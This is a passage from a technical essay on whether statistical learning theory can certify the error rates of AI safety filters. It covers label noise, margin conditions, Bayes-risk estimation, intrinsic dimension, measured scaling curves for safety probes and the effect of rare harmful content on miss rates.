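A written policy applied by several people only partly removes the randomness. Ferrao and colleagues' annotators followed common guidelines and still disagreed often.

### Is η smooth when one word can change the meaning?

"Help me write a phishing email" and "Help me spot a phishing email" differ by one word, but η might be 0.95 for the first and 0.02 for the second. If distance is the number of changed words, η satisfies the smoothness condition with β = 1 and L = 1, because two different texts are at least one word apart and η can't change by more than 1. A condition this loose is useless for learning, because a text's label then implies nothing about the labels of even its closest neighbours.

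A probe measures distance between activations instead. If the language model places the two requests far apart, η can be smooth in the activations even though it is abrupt in the words. Ferrao and colleagues stress that harm often depends on the user's goal, which fiction or role-play can hide, and that harmless prompts may contain alarming words. Smoothness therefore requires the activations to reflect goals more than wording. A tester can refute a claimed value of L by finding one pair of prompts that requires a larger value. For example, if two prompts lie 0.05 apart and their η differs by 0.93, L must be at least 18.6. But testing pairs can't prove an upper limit on L, because η may change faster between two prompts that nobody has compared.

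There is some evidence that harm can change gradually. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 prompts at eleven levels, from benign to clearly harmful. For the 150 prompts that people rated, the ratings rose with the intended level (a rank correlation of 0.59), and raters disagreed more at middle-to-high levels. However, at most two of these prompts came from the same original, so nobody rated all eleven versions of a prompt. The raters also scored the degree of harm from 0 to 100, which is different from the probability of a harmful label.

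If η changes gradually along such a series, it passes through 1/2 and there is no hard margin. With one consistent labelling model, η instead jumps from 0 to 1. In both cases, the classical exponential rate requires an empty gap between harmful and harmless requests.

### Counting borderline prompts

To estimate how much traffic has η near 1/2, a tester can randomly sample prompts from the traffic, collect m independent labels for each, and estimate η by the fraction of harmful labels. The standard error is √(η(1 − η)/m). With five raters and η = 1/2, this is 0.22, so a single prompt's estimate can easily range from 0.3 to 0.7. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters.

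The following example shows what happens if the tester counts every 3–2 split, in either direction, as borderline.

| True η | Share of traffic | Chance of a 3–2 split | Contribution to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 88% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 25.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 62.5% | 1.25% |

The count comes to 4.1% of traffic, about twice the true figure of 2%. Most of the split votes come from prompts with η = 0.8, and the count omits over a third of the truly borderline prompts.

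With 100 raters, the standard error at η = 1/2 falls to 0.05. A prompt with η between 0.4 and 0.6 gets between 30 and 70 harmful votes at least 98% of the time. Dividing the share of prompts with votes in that range by 0.98 therefore gives an upper estimate, apart from sampling error, of the share with η within 0.1 of 1/2. For 1,000 prompts, this takes 100,000 labels. Estimating the share in a narrower range around 1/2 takes far more labels, since a standard error of 0.005 requires 10,000 per prompt.

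Pooling the votes from all prompts is more efficient. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of many coins, each tossed twice. If heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each occur for a quarter of the coins, then almost all the coins must be fair, even though two tosses reveal little about any one coin. The paper's method uses the votes to estimate the averages of η, η² and so on up to η^m, then finds a distribution of η that matches them. With enough prompts, the error is of order 1/m instead of 1/√m, where the error is the average distance the estimated values of η would have to move to match the true distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) proves the same order of error for maximum likelihood when m is small compared with the number of prompts.

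But m labels per prompt contain no information about η beyond those m averages. Tian and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below 1/(4m), or 0.05 for five raters, even with unlimited prompts. This matters for the margin condition, as two imaginary kinds of traffic with three raters per prompt show:

- Half the prompts have η = 0.1 and half have η = 0.9.
- About 36% of prompts have η = 0.49 or 0.51, in equal numbers, and the rest have η = 0 or 1, also in equal numbers.

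The two kinds of traffic produce the same distribution of vote counts, with raters unanimous on 73% of prompts in both. Yet the first has a wide hard margin, while on more than a third of the prompts in the second, a rater is almost equally likely to vote either way.

A small number of labels can still give an upper limit on the share of cases with η near 1/2. If three raters are independent draws from one pool, they are unanimous on a prompt with probability 1 − 3η(1 − η). The 90.29% agreement on the 1,050 pairs then implies that η(1 − η) averages about 0.032. Since η(1 − η) is at least 0.24 when η is between 0.4 and 0.6, at most about 13.5% of the pairs can lie in that range, before allowing for sampling error. Narrowing the range to the single point 1/2 lowers the limit only to 13%, so these data can't show that the share falls to zero as the range shrinks. The assumption of independent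 draws from one pool is also rough, because one rater was a model and the two humans marked very different numbers of pairs as harmful.

### Estimating the Bayes risk

A classifier's error is its excess risk plus the Bayes risk, so bounding the error requires knowing or bounding both. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes risk from soft labels, which are values of η for a random sample of inputs. They average min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), the Bayes classifier's chance of error on x, over the sample. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes risk with 95% confidence.

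The method doesn't need a classifier or the inputs, so the dimension d has no effect. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) instead estimates the Bayes risk from inputs that have one label each. With 1,000 dimensions and smoothness 1, halving the bound on its typical error takes about 10^301 times as much data.

In practice, testers have to replace exact soft labels with the average of a few votes, and the resulting estimate of the Bayes risk tends to be too low. If η = 1/2, the Bayes classifier errs half the time. But five votes always split unevenly, and the minority averages 31% of them, so the estimated risk is 31%. With one vote per prompt, the estimate is always zero. Underestimating the Bayes risk is dangerous for a certificate because it makes the bound on the filter's error too low.

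Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, show that with m labels per prompt, the average underestimate shrinks as 1/m where η is far from 1/2 but may shrink only as 1/√m close to 1/2. They also give an upper limit on the underestimate that a tester can compute from m and any upper bound on the Bayes risk. For a filter known to err on at most 5% of traffic, this limit is about 2.5 points with 100 labels per prompt. With five labels it is about 19 points, which is useless because the Bayes risk is already known to be at most 5%. Ishida and colleagues can remove the bias if the tester knows which label is more likely for each prompt, but that label is the Bayes classifier's output, which the filter is being trained to predict.

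A language model's stated confidence is a cheaper source of soft labels, but it may be distorted, and calibration alone doesn't solve this. Calibration means that, for example, 70% of inputs with a score of 0.7 are harmful, and a score can meet this condition without distinguishing between inputs at all. If half the traffic is certainly harmful and half certainly harmless, a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives an estimated Bayes risk of 50%, when the true risk is zero.

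Ushio and colleagues prove that isotonic calibration works if the confidences at least rank the inputs in order of η. The method uses one real label per input and fits the best non-decreasing curve from confidence to label. The error falls as n^(−1/3), but the constant is unspecified, and a tester would also have to justify the ranking assumption.

Soft labels must also come from the same labelling process as the filter's labels. Ushio and colleagues describe an image dataset where the soft labels came from people who saw blurrier pictures than the original labellers did. The estimated Bayes risk was higher than a classifier's measured error, which is impossible for the true Bayes risk. Estimating the Bayes risk from a crowd's votes could be similarly misleading for a filter trained on expert labels.

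When harm is rare, a filter that blocks nothing has a low error rate, so the plain Bayes risk is not very informative. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the method to the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on harmful and on harmless inputs. If the share of harmful inputs is known, the guarantee is as good as for the plain Bayes risk. If the share is unknown and is in fact 1%, their 95% bound on the estimation error with 10,000 exact soft labels is 63 percentage points, which is more than the largest possible value of the best balanced error, 50%.

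### Why no dataset can confirm α

The exponent α describes how fast the share of traffic with η(x) within t of 1/2 shrinks as t tends to 0. In an example from *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025), x is uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = 1/2 + cx^b. Here α = 1/b, which depends only on the shape of η arbitrarily close to x = 0.

If traffic has a hard margin and we change η on a set containing 1/(100n) of the inputs so that it follows this curve with b = 100, the exponent α drops from infinity to 0.01. But about 99% of the time, a random sample of n prompts contains nothing from the changed set. The data then look exactly as they would have without the change, no matter how many labels we collect for each prompt.

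A change in the other direction is just as easy to hide. For any traffic, setting η to exactly 1/2 wherever it is within 1/(100n) of 1/2 creates a hard margin, though an extremely narrow one, because the margin condition ignores inputs with η exactly 1/2. With one label per prompt, the chance that this alters any of the n labels is at most 1%. So n examples can neither confirm a value of α nor rule one out. Assuming that η is smooth would restrict these changes, but data can't confirm smoothness either.

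Researchers can fit an exponent when they know the distribution. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) fits an exponent of 0.88 for a similar condition in a synthetic model, using values of t from 0.00001 to 0.001. Measuring η for a real prompt with a standard error of 0.00001 would take 2.5 billion labels.

A claim that specifies both α and C₀ can at least be refuted. For example, α = 1 and C₀ = 0.1 imply that at most 1% of traffic has η within 0.1 of 1/2, so a tester who finds 3% has refuted the claim.

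A check at one fixed t also gives a usable limit without a value for α. Suppose a tester establishes that at most 3% of traffic has η within 0.1 of 1/2. A wrong verdict on such a prompt adds at most 0.2 to the excess risk, so these prompts add at most 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6 percentage points. This limit doesn't shrink with more training data, so it can't support a fast rate, but certifying one finished filter doesn't require one.

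The remaining 97% of traffic is harder to deal with. The filter makes no excess errors there if its score is always within 0.1 of η, but checking this requires a confidence interval for η on new inputs. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals that are valid for every distribution when each training input has one label. If no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, any such interval that contains η with 95% probability must also contain the new input's label, 0 or 1, with 95% probability. The intervals therefore can't shrink to zero length, however large n is, unless the labels have no randomness. If η = 1/2 everywhere, their average length must be at least 0.95. Shorter intervals require an assumption such as smoothness.

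Developers can enforce some assumptions by altering the data. *Statistical performance of support vector machines* (2008) suggests flipping a small share of training labels at random to keep η away from 0 and 1. But this can't create a hard margin, because random flips move every η towards 1/2.

### Testing the consequences of a noise assumption

In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by testing whether a learned classifier is close to the best one. Their algorithm either rejects the dataset or accepts it and outputs a classifier. If it accepts, with high probability the classifier's error is within a chosen ε of the lowest error of any halfspace through the origin, whatever the true distribution. It must also accept, with high probability, when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels come from a halfspace with a hard margin.

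Acceptance therefore doesn't prove that the hard margin holds. The test could still miss a change to η on a tiny share of inputs, but such a change would hardly affect the classifier's error.

The algorithm first uses an existing method to find a candidate halfspace. It then has to rule out a much better one. Checking every alternative would take time exponential in the dimension d, so the algorithm instead cuts the input space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and compares simple averages within each strip with the values they would have under a Gaussian distribution. If these match, the candidate and any other halfspace disagree on a share of inputs nearly proportional to the angle between their boundaries. Further tests on the labels can then show, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, that no other halfspace has a much lower error.

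This works only if the noise rate stays a fixed distance below 1/2. If every label is a coin toss, every classifier has an error of 50%, so every classifier is optimal. But it is hard to certify that the labels are coin tosses, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from the labels in some datasets where a halfspace does much better.

A halfspace through the origin also labels half of all Gaussian inputs harmful, which is unrealistic for a filter. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction, but learning gets harder as the harmful share gets smaller. The required number of examples is d raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/h², where h is the smallest value of |2η − 1|. If at most 10% of labels are wrong on any input, 1/h² is about 1.6; if up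 to 40% are wrong, it is 25. The paper also gives evidence that efficient algorithms can't avoid this growth.

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to accept unless the inputs are Gaussian. A probe's activations may well not be, so the developer may get a rejection and no certificate. Even if the algorithm accepts, the developer knows only that the classifier is close to the best halfspace, whose own error is unknown and may be far above the Bayes risk.

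## What error figures do the bounds give for a filter of realistic size?

Suppose the untestable assumptions hold, η has smoothness β = 1 and margin exponent α = 1, and the developer has a million labelled examples, about as many as Alfano and colleagues or the Qwen Team used. Calculating an error figure also requires a value for the constant that multiplies the rate in each bound. The calculations below set every unknown constant to 1. This choice is arbitrary, and the true constants could be far larger or smaller, so the results illustrate how the bounds behave but do not guarantee any filter's error.

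### The classical rates

The table evaluates Audibert and Tsybakov's two rates. A bound of 0.10 means an average excess risk of at most 10 percentage points.

| Dimension d | Bound at n = 1,000,000, density floor | Bound at n = 1,000,000, any density | Examples needed for a bound of 0.001, density floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 10^9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 10^18 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 10^33 |
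| 768 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 10^1155 |

Many text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) have 768 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the bound on excess risk is 0.96, which is nearly useless because excess risk cannot exceed 1. Doubling the data lowers the bound by only 0.2%. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) also attributes slow progress in high-dimensional problems to a small exponent, which limits the gain from doubling the sample.

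The figure for ten dimensions bounds only the excess risk. To bound the total error, we add the Bayes risk, which is 3.52% for the coding assistant with three kinds of prompt, and get about 13.5%. A filter that passes everything errs on 10.08% of that traffic, so a trained filter could satisfy the bound and still make more errors than having no filter.

The exponential rate under a hard margin can give much better figures. With its other constants set to 1, the bound is exp(−n h^d t₀²), where h = t₀/L is the width of the estimator's neighbourhood. If labels are at least 90% consistent on every input, t₀ is 0.4. With a million examples, the bound is 0.00000005 for d = 10 and L = 1, but it rises to 0.98 if L is 2 and to 0.998 if L stays at 1 and d is 20. Testing pairs of prompts can't prove an upper limit on L, so a developer could not tell whether the bound was close to 0 or so close to 1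 that it guaranteed almost nothing.

### The transformer theorem

Kohler and Krzyżak's bounds for transformers trained by gradient descent are a power of n times a power of log n. The next table again uses a million examples and a constant of 1. In the best case, β is at least d\*, the number of inputs at each stage of the composition.

| Bound | Log factor | Power of n | Product | Falls below 1 at about |
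|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower rate, best case | 2,600 | 0.1 | 260 | n = 10^34 |
| Slower rate, β = 1 and d\* = 4 | 2,600 | 0.32 | 830 | n = 10^82 |
| Faster rate, best case | 7 million | 0.01 | 70,000 | n = 10^34 |
| Faster rate, β = 1 and d\* = 4 | 7 million | 0.1 | 700,000 | n = 10^82 |

Any value above 1 is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The "faster" bound is larger here because its log factor is the square of the other's. In the best case, both bounds rise with more data until n reaches about 66 million, because the log factor at first grows faster than the power of n shrinks.

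Log factors often come from the method of proof, and a sharper proof might remove them. The best-case figures would then be 0.1 and 0.01. With the log factor, the slower bound could guarantee an excess risk of at most 1% at a million examples only if its constant were below 0.00004.

### What the constants depend on

Audibert and Tsybakov's constant depends on several factors, but the developer chooses only the weights that the estimator gives to nearby examples. The rest, such as L, C₀ and the limits on the input density, describe the traffic and the labelling process.

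These quantities can matter more than the sample size. When β = 1, doubling L halves the distance over which one label is informative about another. Covering a region in d dimensions then takes 2^d times as many neighbourhoods, so the same bound requires 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions. In the earlier example of two nearby prompts with very different values of η, L had to be at least 18.6. If the constant is 1 when L = 1, raising L to 18.6 increases the bound for ten dimensions from 0.10 to about 13.

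Some steps in the theory do have explicit constants. Audibert and Tsybakov's conversion from squared error to excess risk is one of them. For α = 1 it gives

excess risk ≤ 3.78 × C₀^(1/3) × (average squared error of η̂)^(2/3).

If C₀ = 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.001, meaning η̂ is typically off by about 0.03, the excess risk is at most 3%. But the theorem on how fast the squared error falls with n has its own unspecified constant.

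Kohler and Krzyżak don't give the values of their constants or list what those constants depend on. Their bounds also hold only for "sufficiently large" n, which could mean n of at least 10^100. Audibert and Tsybakov's theorem holds for every n, but its constant may be so large that the bound is uninformative for realistic samples. For example, if a bound of n^(−1/6) holds from n = 10^12 onwards, then 100 × n^(−1/6) holds for every n, because it is at least 1 for all smaller samples and an error rate can't exceed 1. At a million examples this bound is 10, so it doesn't limit the error.

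Other conditions of the transformer theorem are just as hard to apply to a single filter. The number of layers must be "sufficiently large" and the permitted movement of the inner weights must be "sufficiently small". The number of transformers must grow faster than a certain function of n, which is a condition on an infinite sequence of ever larger classifiers. A developer who has trained one classifier on a million examples can't tell whether it belongs to such a sequence.

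### The average filter and the one in use

Both theorems bound the average excess risk over possible training sets. By Markov's inequality, the bound for a single filter at 95% confidence is twenty times as large, so a bound of 0.10 becomes 2. Certifying an excess risk of 1% with 95% confidence this way requires a bound of 0.0005 on the average, which takes about 6 × 10^19 examples in ten dimensions.

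Markov's inequality allows for the worst case in how results vary between training runs, but actual filters seem to vary much less. *ExpGuard* (2026) trained a filter for specialised domains three times from different random seeds. Its F1 score, which combines missed harmful texts and false alarms, ranged from 85.0 to 85.7 for prompts on public benchmarks and from 91.4 to 93.3 for responses on the paper's own test set. However, three runs are too few to rule out a failure that happens once in twenty, and these runs varied only the seed, not the training data.

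For simpler classifiers, theorems can apply directly to the trained filter with little increase in the bound. The bound in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* holds with probability 1 − δ and depends on δ only through the sum V + log(1/δ), where V is the VC dimension. A linear probe that reads 3,584 activations has V = 3,585, and 95% confidence adds 3 to this. With a million examples, α = 1 and a constant of 1, the excess risk is at most 2.3%. This is far lower than the figures for smooth η in high dimension, but the theorem assumes that the Bayes classifier is linear in the activations. It also applies to the best learning method, which need not be gradient descent.

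### Does text have fewer dimensions than its embedding?

The best objection to these discouraging figures is that they are calculated with the wrong dimension. The texts people write may occupy a low-dimensional surface within the embedding space, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is still two-dimensional in a three-dimensional room. The dimension of that surface is called the data's intrinsic dimension.

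*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) used this idea to explain how error falls as networks grow. A network divides the surface into small regions, and halving their width takes 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the intrinsic dimension. A similar argument applies to data. When β = 1, Audibert and Tsybakov's bound for arbitrary input densities still holds if the intrinsic dimension replaces the input dimension. Its proof depends only on how many functions are needed to approximate every candidate η on the inputs that occur, and fewer are needed on a surface of lower dimension.

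In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of embeddings for 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Their method compares the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, because those distances tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. For models instructed to prepare the text for classification, the estimates ranged from 22 to 37, although each embedding had between 768 and 4,096 numbers.

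*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimated the dimension of the neighbourhood around single texts. The researchers used a language model to write 3,000 variations of a biomedical text and embedded them in 768 dimensions. The estimated dimension was between 10 and 21 with one model and between 4 and 32 with another, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the writing.

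These measurements support the first part of the reply, that text occupies far fewer dimensions than its embedding, but they don't make the bounds useful. With a constant of 1 and a million examples, the bound that holds for any density is 0.33 at d = 22 and 0.50 at d = 37. If we divide a 22-dimensional cube into a million equal cells, one per example, each cell is more than half as wide as the cube, so most inputs have no close neighbours in the training set.

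The estimates of intrinsic dimension, d, are also too uncertain to certify a filter's error. The bound rises from 0.02 at d = 4 to 0.45 at d = 32. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) reports that its estimates are sensitive to the choice of embedding model and can vary between runs. None of these studies measured the traffic of a safety filter, which includes text that attackers have deliberately made unusual.

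A pretrained representation might also make η depend on only a few of the surface's dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found some evidence for this too. They trained logistic regression classifiers on five tasks, including recognising toxic comments, using only the first few numbers of each embedding. For two large models, the average score hardly fell when they kept just eight numbers out of several thousand. If η depended on only eight numbers, the bound for any density would be 0.08. But this result shows only that the discarded numbers added little for logistic regression, and the Bayes classifier might still make good use of them.

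### Can intrinsic dimension predict a learning curve?

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved that for β = 1 the squared error of a transformer that fits noise-free data as well as possible falls as n^(−2/(2+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the intrinsic dimension. They then trained small language models on three datasets, estimated d for each, and found that the predicted exponents were within 0.02 of the measured ones.

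That test is less demanding than it seems, because the predicted exponent at d = 20 is 0.091, and a margin of ±0.02 covers every d from about 16 to 26. Halving the error takes about 500 times as much data at the low end of this range and 18,000 times as much at the high end. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) says that no earlier theory could quantitatively predict these exponents for any modern language model. Its own formula predicts them from how quickly correlations between words fade with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word, not from intrinsic dimension. Both papers study next-word prediction, not harm classification.

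Even if the exponent were accurate, the constant would still be unknown. Havrilla and Liao's bound contains an explicit factor of D × d², where D is the number of embedding dimensions. For D = 768 and d = 20, this factor alone is about 307,000, and the bound on the squared error at a million examples is about 87,000, even though the squared error of an estimate of η cannot exceed 1.

### Are the worst cases too pessimistic?

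Harmful text may also be much easier to classify than the worst-case distributions behind the minimax rates. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) describes universal learning, a setting where the distribution stays fixed as n grows. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, and the class meets a technical condition on its complexity, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, with no dimension in the exponent. This rate is harder to use for certification because the constant may depend on the distribution, which the developer doesn't know.

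The shape of a learning curve may also have little to do with geometry. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* gives an example in which a learner meets situations whose frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common occurs in proportion to k^(−(1+z)). The share of situations the learner hasn't yet mastered falls as n^(−z/(1+z)), which is n^(−1/2) for z = 1. A filter might learn this way if its remaining errors were mostly on rare kinds of request.

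Researchers can measure learning curves directly. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that error fell as a power of n in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with exponents between 0 and 0.5. For safety filters, the most extensive measurements are in Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026). They trained probes on 20 language models, using between 32 and a million labels. Each training text had a near-identical twin with the opposite label, such as a request about printing banknotes and one about printing stage money.

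Wu and Wei define a probe's error as the probability that it scores a random harmless text above a random harmful one. It starts at 0.5 and falls towards a floor that depends on the language model:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) / (1 + (n/n₀)^k).

n₀ is the number of labels at which the probe has closed half its initial gap to the floor. For large n, the gap shrinks as n^(−k). The table gives the fitted k for four tasks, with probes that read every layer of the Qwen2.5 models.

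| Task | k | Extra data needed to halve the gap | Labels for an error of 0.10, 7B model | Labels for an error of 0.10, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.42 | 5.2 times | 920 | 120 |
| Harmful requests hidden in an agent's data | 0.37 | 6.5 times | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violations | 0.73 | 2.6 times | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| Harmful requests inside jailbreaks | 0.94 | 2.1 times | not reached with a million | 20,000 |

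These probes learn far faster than the minimax rate for smooth η in twenty dimensions, at which halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data. Their speed supports the view that worst-case rates are too pessimistic for filters built on pretrained models. It doesn't refute the theorems, because linear probes estimate a fixed number of weights, and simpler theory predicts that they converge quickly to the best linear probe.

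On the same texts and labels, the floor falls as the language model gets larger, so it can't consist only of label noise. Part of it must be excess risk that more labels would not remove. An exponent, whether proved or measured, doesn't determine how large the error is. The jailbreak probes have the steepest curve of the four, yet at 7 billion parameters they are the only ones that don't reach an error of 0.10 with a million labels, because their floor is above 0.10.

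These curves also don't give a misclassification rate. Half of Wu and Wei's test texts are harmful, and on such a test set, an error of 0.05 by their measure is compatible with a misclassification rate from 2.5% to about 16%, even at the best threshold. The error also depends on how difficult the texts are. On 14 public safety datasets, where the words alone often reveal the label, half of the probes ranked at least 90% of pairs correctly after only 32 labels.

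A developer could still use a measured curve to forecast the effect of more labels. When Wu and Wei fitted their formula to results with up to 100,000 labels, it predicted the error at a million labels to within 0.02 in 52% of 42 cases. Such a forecast helps with planning a labelling budget, but it is a weak guarantee because a miss of 0.02 is large when the error itself is 0.05. Once the probe is trained, the developer can test it on held-out examples instead.

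## Does a bound on overall error limit how much harmful content gets through?

The bounds so far limit the misclassification rate, but operators need to know about missed attacks and needless blocks separately. A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. If p is the prevalence, the share of all inputs that are harmful, then

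misclassification rate = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

If one input in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing errs on only 0.1% of traffic. A certified bound of 0.1% on overall error therefore allows a filter to miss every harmful input. If a fraction p of inputs is harmful, a bound B on overall error limits the miss rate only to B/p, so B must be well below p to be useful. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% in this example requires a bound of 0.01%. Reaching that bound takes 10^12 examples at the classical rate for four dimensions, assuming α = β = 1, an input density bounded away from zero and a constant of 1, even if the Bayes risk is zero.

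A useful filter can also have a higher overall error than no filter. If one input in a thousand is harmful, a filter that catches 99% of harmful inputs and blocks 1% of harmless ones has an overall error of 1%, ten times that of a filter that blocks nothing. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023) point out in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* that training to minimise overall error on such data often produces a classifier that always predicts the common class.

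More data may not help, because the Bayes classifier can have a high miss rate. For the coding assistant with three kinds of prompt, the Bayes classifier passes all the ordinary coding questions, including the few harmful ones, which make up 17.9% of all harmful inputs. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (Singh and Khim, 2021) describes a more extreme case called uniform class imbalance, in which η(x) never rises above some small number r because the input only partly reveals the class. Its examples are rare diseases and fraud. A filter would face the same problem if attackers and students sent identical requests. When r is below 1/2, the Bayes classifier blocks nothing, so a filter can have an excess risk of zero and a miss rate of 100%.

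### How rare is harmful content?

Platforms usually measure prevalence by views. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues define it for Pinterest as the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives similar figures for Facebook, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many messages show signs of serious distress.

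| Content | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook, second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% of views |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook, second quarter of 2026 | 0.07–0.08% of views |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, ChatGPT, October 2025 | 0.05% of messages |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, October 2025 | 0.03% of messages |
| Possible psychosis or mania, ChatGPT, October 2025 | 0.01% of messages |

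In every row but the first, a bound of 0.1% on overall error would allow a filter to miss everything.

None of these figures exactly matches the prevalence a safety filter faces. Meta credits a recent fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, so its figures describe what got past moderation. The share among all posts is presumably higher. OpenAI's categories are signs of distress, which a filter would not necessarily block.

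The figures also depend on how people label the samples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process. A miss-rate bound computed as B/p would have fallen by about a third even if the filter had not changed.

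### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

One remedy is to weight misses more heavily than false alarms. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification* (Kamalaruban and Williamson, 2018) gives a miss weight 1 − c and a false alarm weight c. If an input x is harmful with probability η(x), passing it has expected loss (1 − c)η(x) and blocking it has expected loss c(1 − η(x)), so the best rule blocks x when η(x) exceeds c. If a miss is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold c is 0.01.

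This rule blocks all of the coding assistant's traffic, because even ordinary coding questions have η = 0.02. Two of every 100 such questions are harmful. Missing both would count as much as 198 false alarms, while blocking all 100 causes only 98.

Developers may choose such a threshold without intending to, because weighting an error rate is different from weighting each error. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. If those weights multiply error rates and the prevalence is 0.1%, a single miss counts about 100 times as much as a single false alarm, because there are 999 harmless inputs for each harmful one. Giving the two error rates equal weight, as the balanced error does, moves the best threshold to η = p, which is 0.001 here.

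Much of the classical theory survives the change of threshold. The excess cost is the average of |η(x) − c| over the inputs where the filter and the best rule disagree. Singh and Khim state the margin condition around an arbitrary threshold, which for c becomes

P(|η(X) − c| ≤ t) ≤ C₀ t^α,

and *Multiclass Classification via Class-Weighted Nearest Neighbors* (2020) uses a similar weighted condition. With c in place of 1/2, Audibert and Tsybakov's proof then gives the same rate as before. Their assumptions about smoothness and input density don't involve the threshold at all.

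The margin condition, however, is much harder to support at a threshold of 0.01 than at 1/2. Most ordinary traffic has η close to zero, which is now close to the threshold. If 90% of traffic has η of at most 0.02, then that 90% lies within 0.01 of the threshold, and a margin exponent of 1 requires C₀ to be at least 90, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example of borderline traffic around 1/2.

A hard margin around c = 0.01 can't be wider than 0.01 if the filter should pass any of the traffic, because η can't be negative. Such a narrow margin is difficult to detect. The best rule passes a prompt with η = 0 and blocks one with η = 0.02, but 100 independent labels for the second prompt would all be "harmless" 13% of the time.

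Small labelling mistakes also matter more when the threshold is low. If labellers wrongly mark 2% of plainly harmless prompts as harmful, η is 0.02 for plainly harmless prompts, and the best rule for these labels blocks all of them if the threshold is below 0.02. At a threshold of 1/2, the best rule would still allow them.

Weighting the errors doesn't make a loose bound informative either. With c = 0.01, a bound B on the average cost limits the miss rate to B/(0.99p), almost the same limit as without weights. The weights change which filter is best, but the bound must still be well below the prevalence p to be informative about misses.

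A bound on cost is also tighter because mistakes near the threshold add little to the cost. In the miss rate, however, a missed harmful input just above the threshold counts as much as any other. Singh and Khim's result for general performance measures therefore has a term of order ε^α instead of ε^(1+α), where ε is the largest error of the estimate of η on any input.

### Counting the harmful examples

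When harm is rare, the number of harmful examples can matter more than the total. For classifier families of limited complexity, Aghbalou and colleagues bound the excess balanced error by a multiple of 1/√(np), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and np is the expected number that are harmful. Earlier bounds were of order 1/(p√n). With a million examples, p = 0.001 and a constant of 1 in both bounds, the new bound is about 0.03, while the older one is 1, which is useless.

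They also prove a faster rate of 1/(np) for linear classifiers with bounded weights and losses such as the logistic loss. This rate bounds the excess loss over the best such classifier, which may itself have a high miss rate. The constant in the bound depends on how the inputs are spread within each class, so the developer doesn't know its value.

The k-nearest-neighbour rule shows why the number of harmful examples matters. With k = 1,000 and p = 0.001, a typical neighbourhood contains about one harmful example, too few to estimate η there. In Aghbalou and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 examples, the rule did little better than guessing when kp was small, even though it used the balanced threshold.

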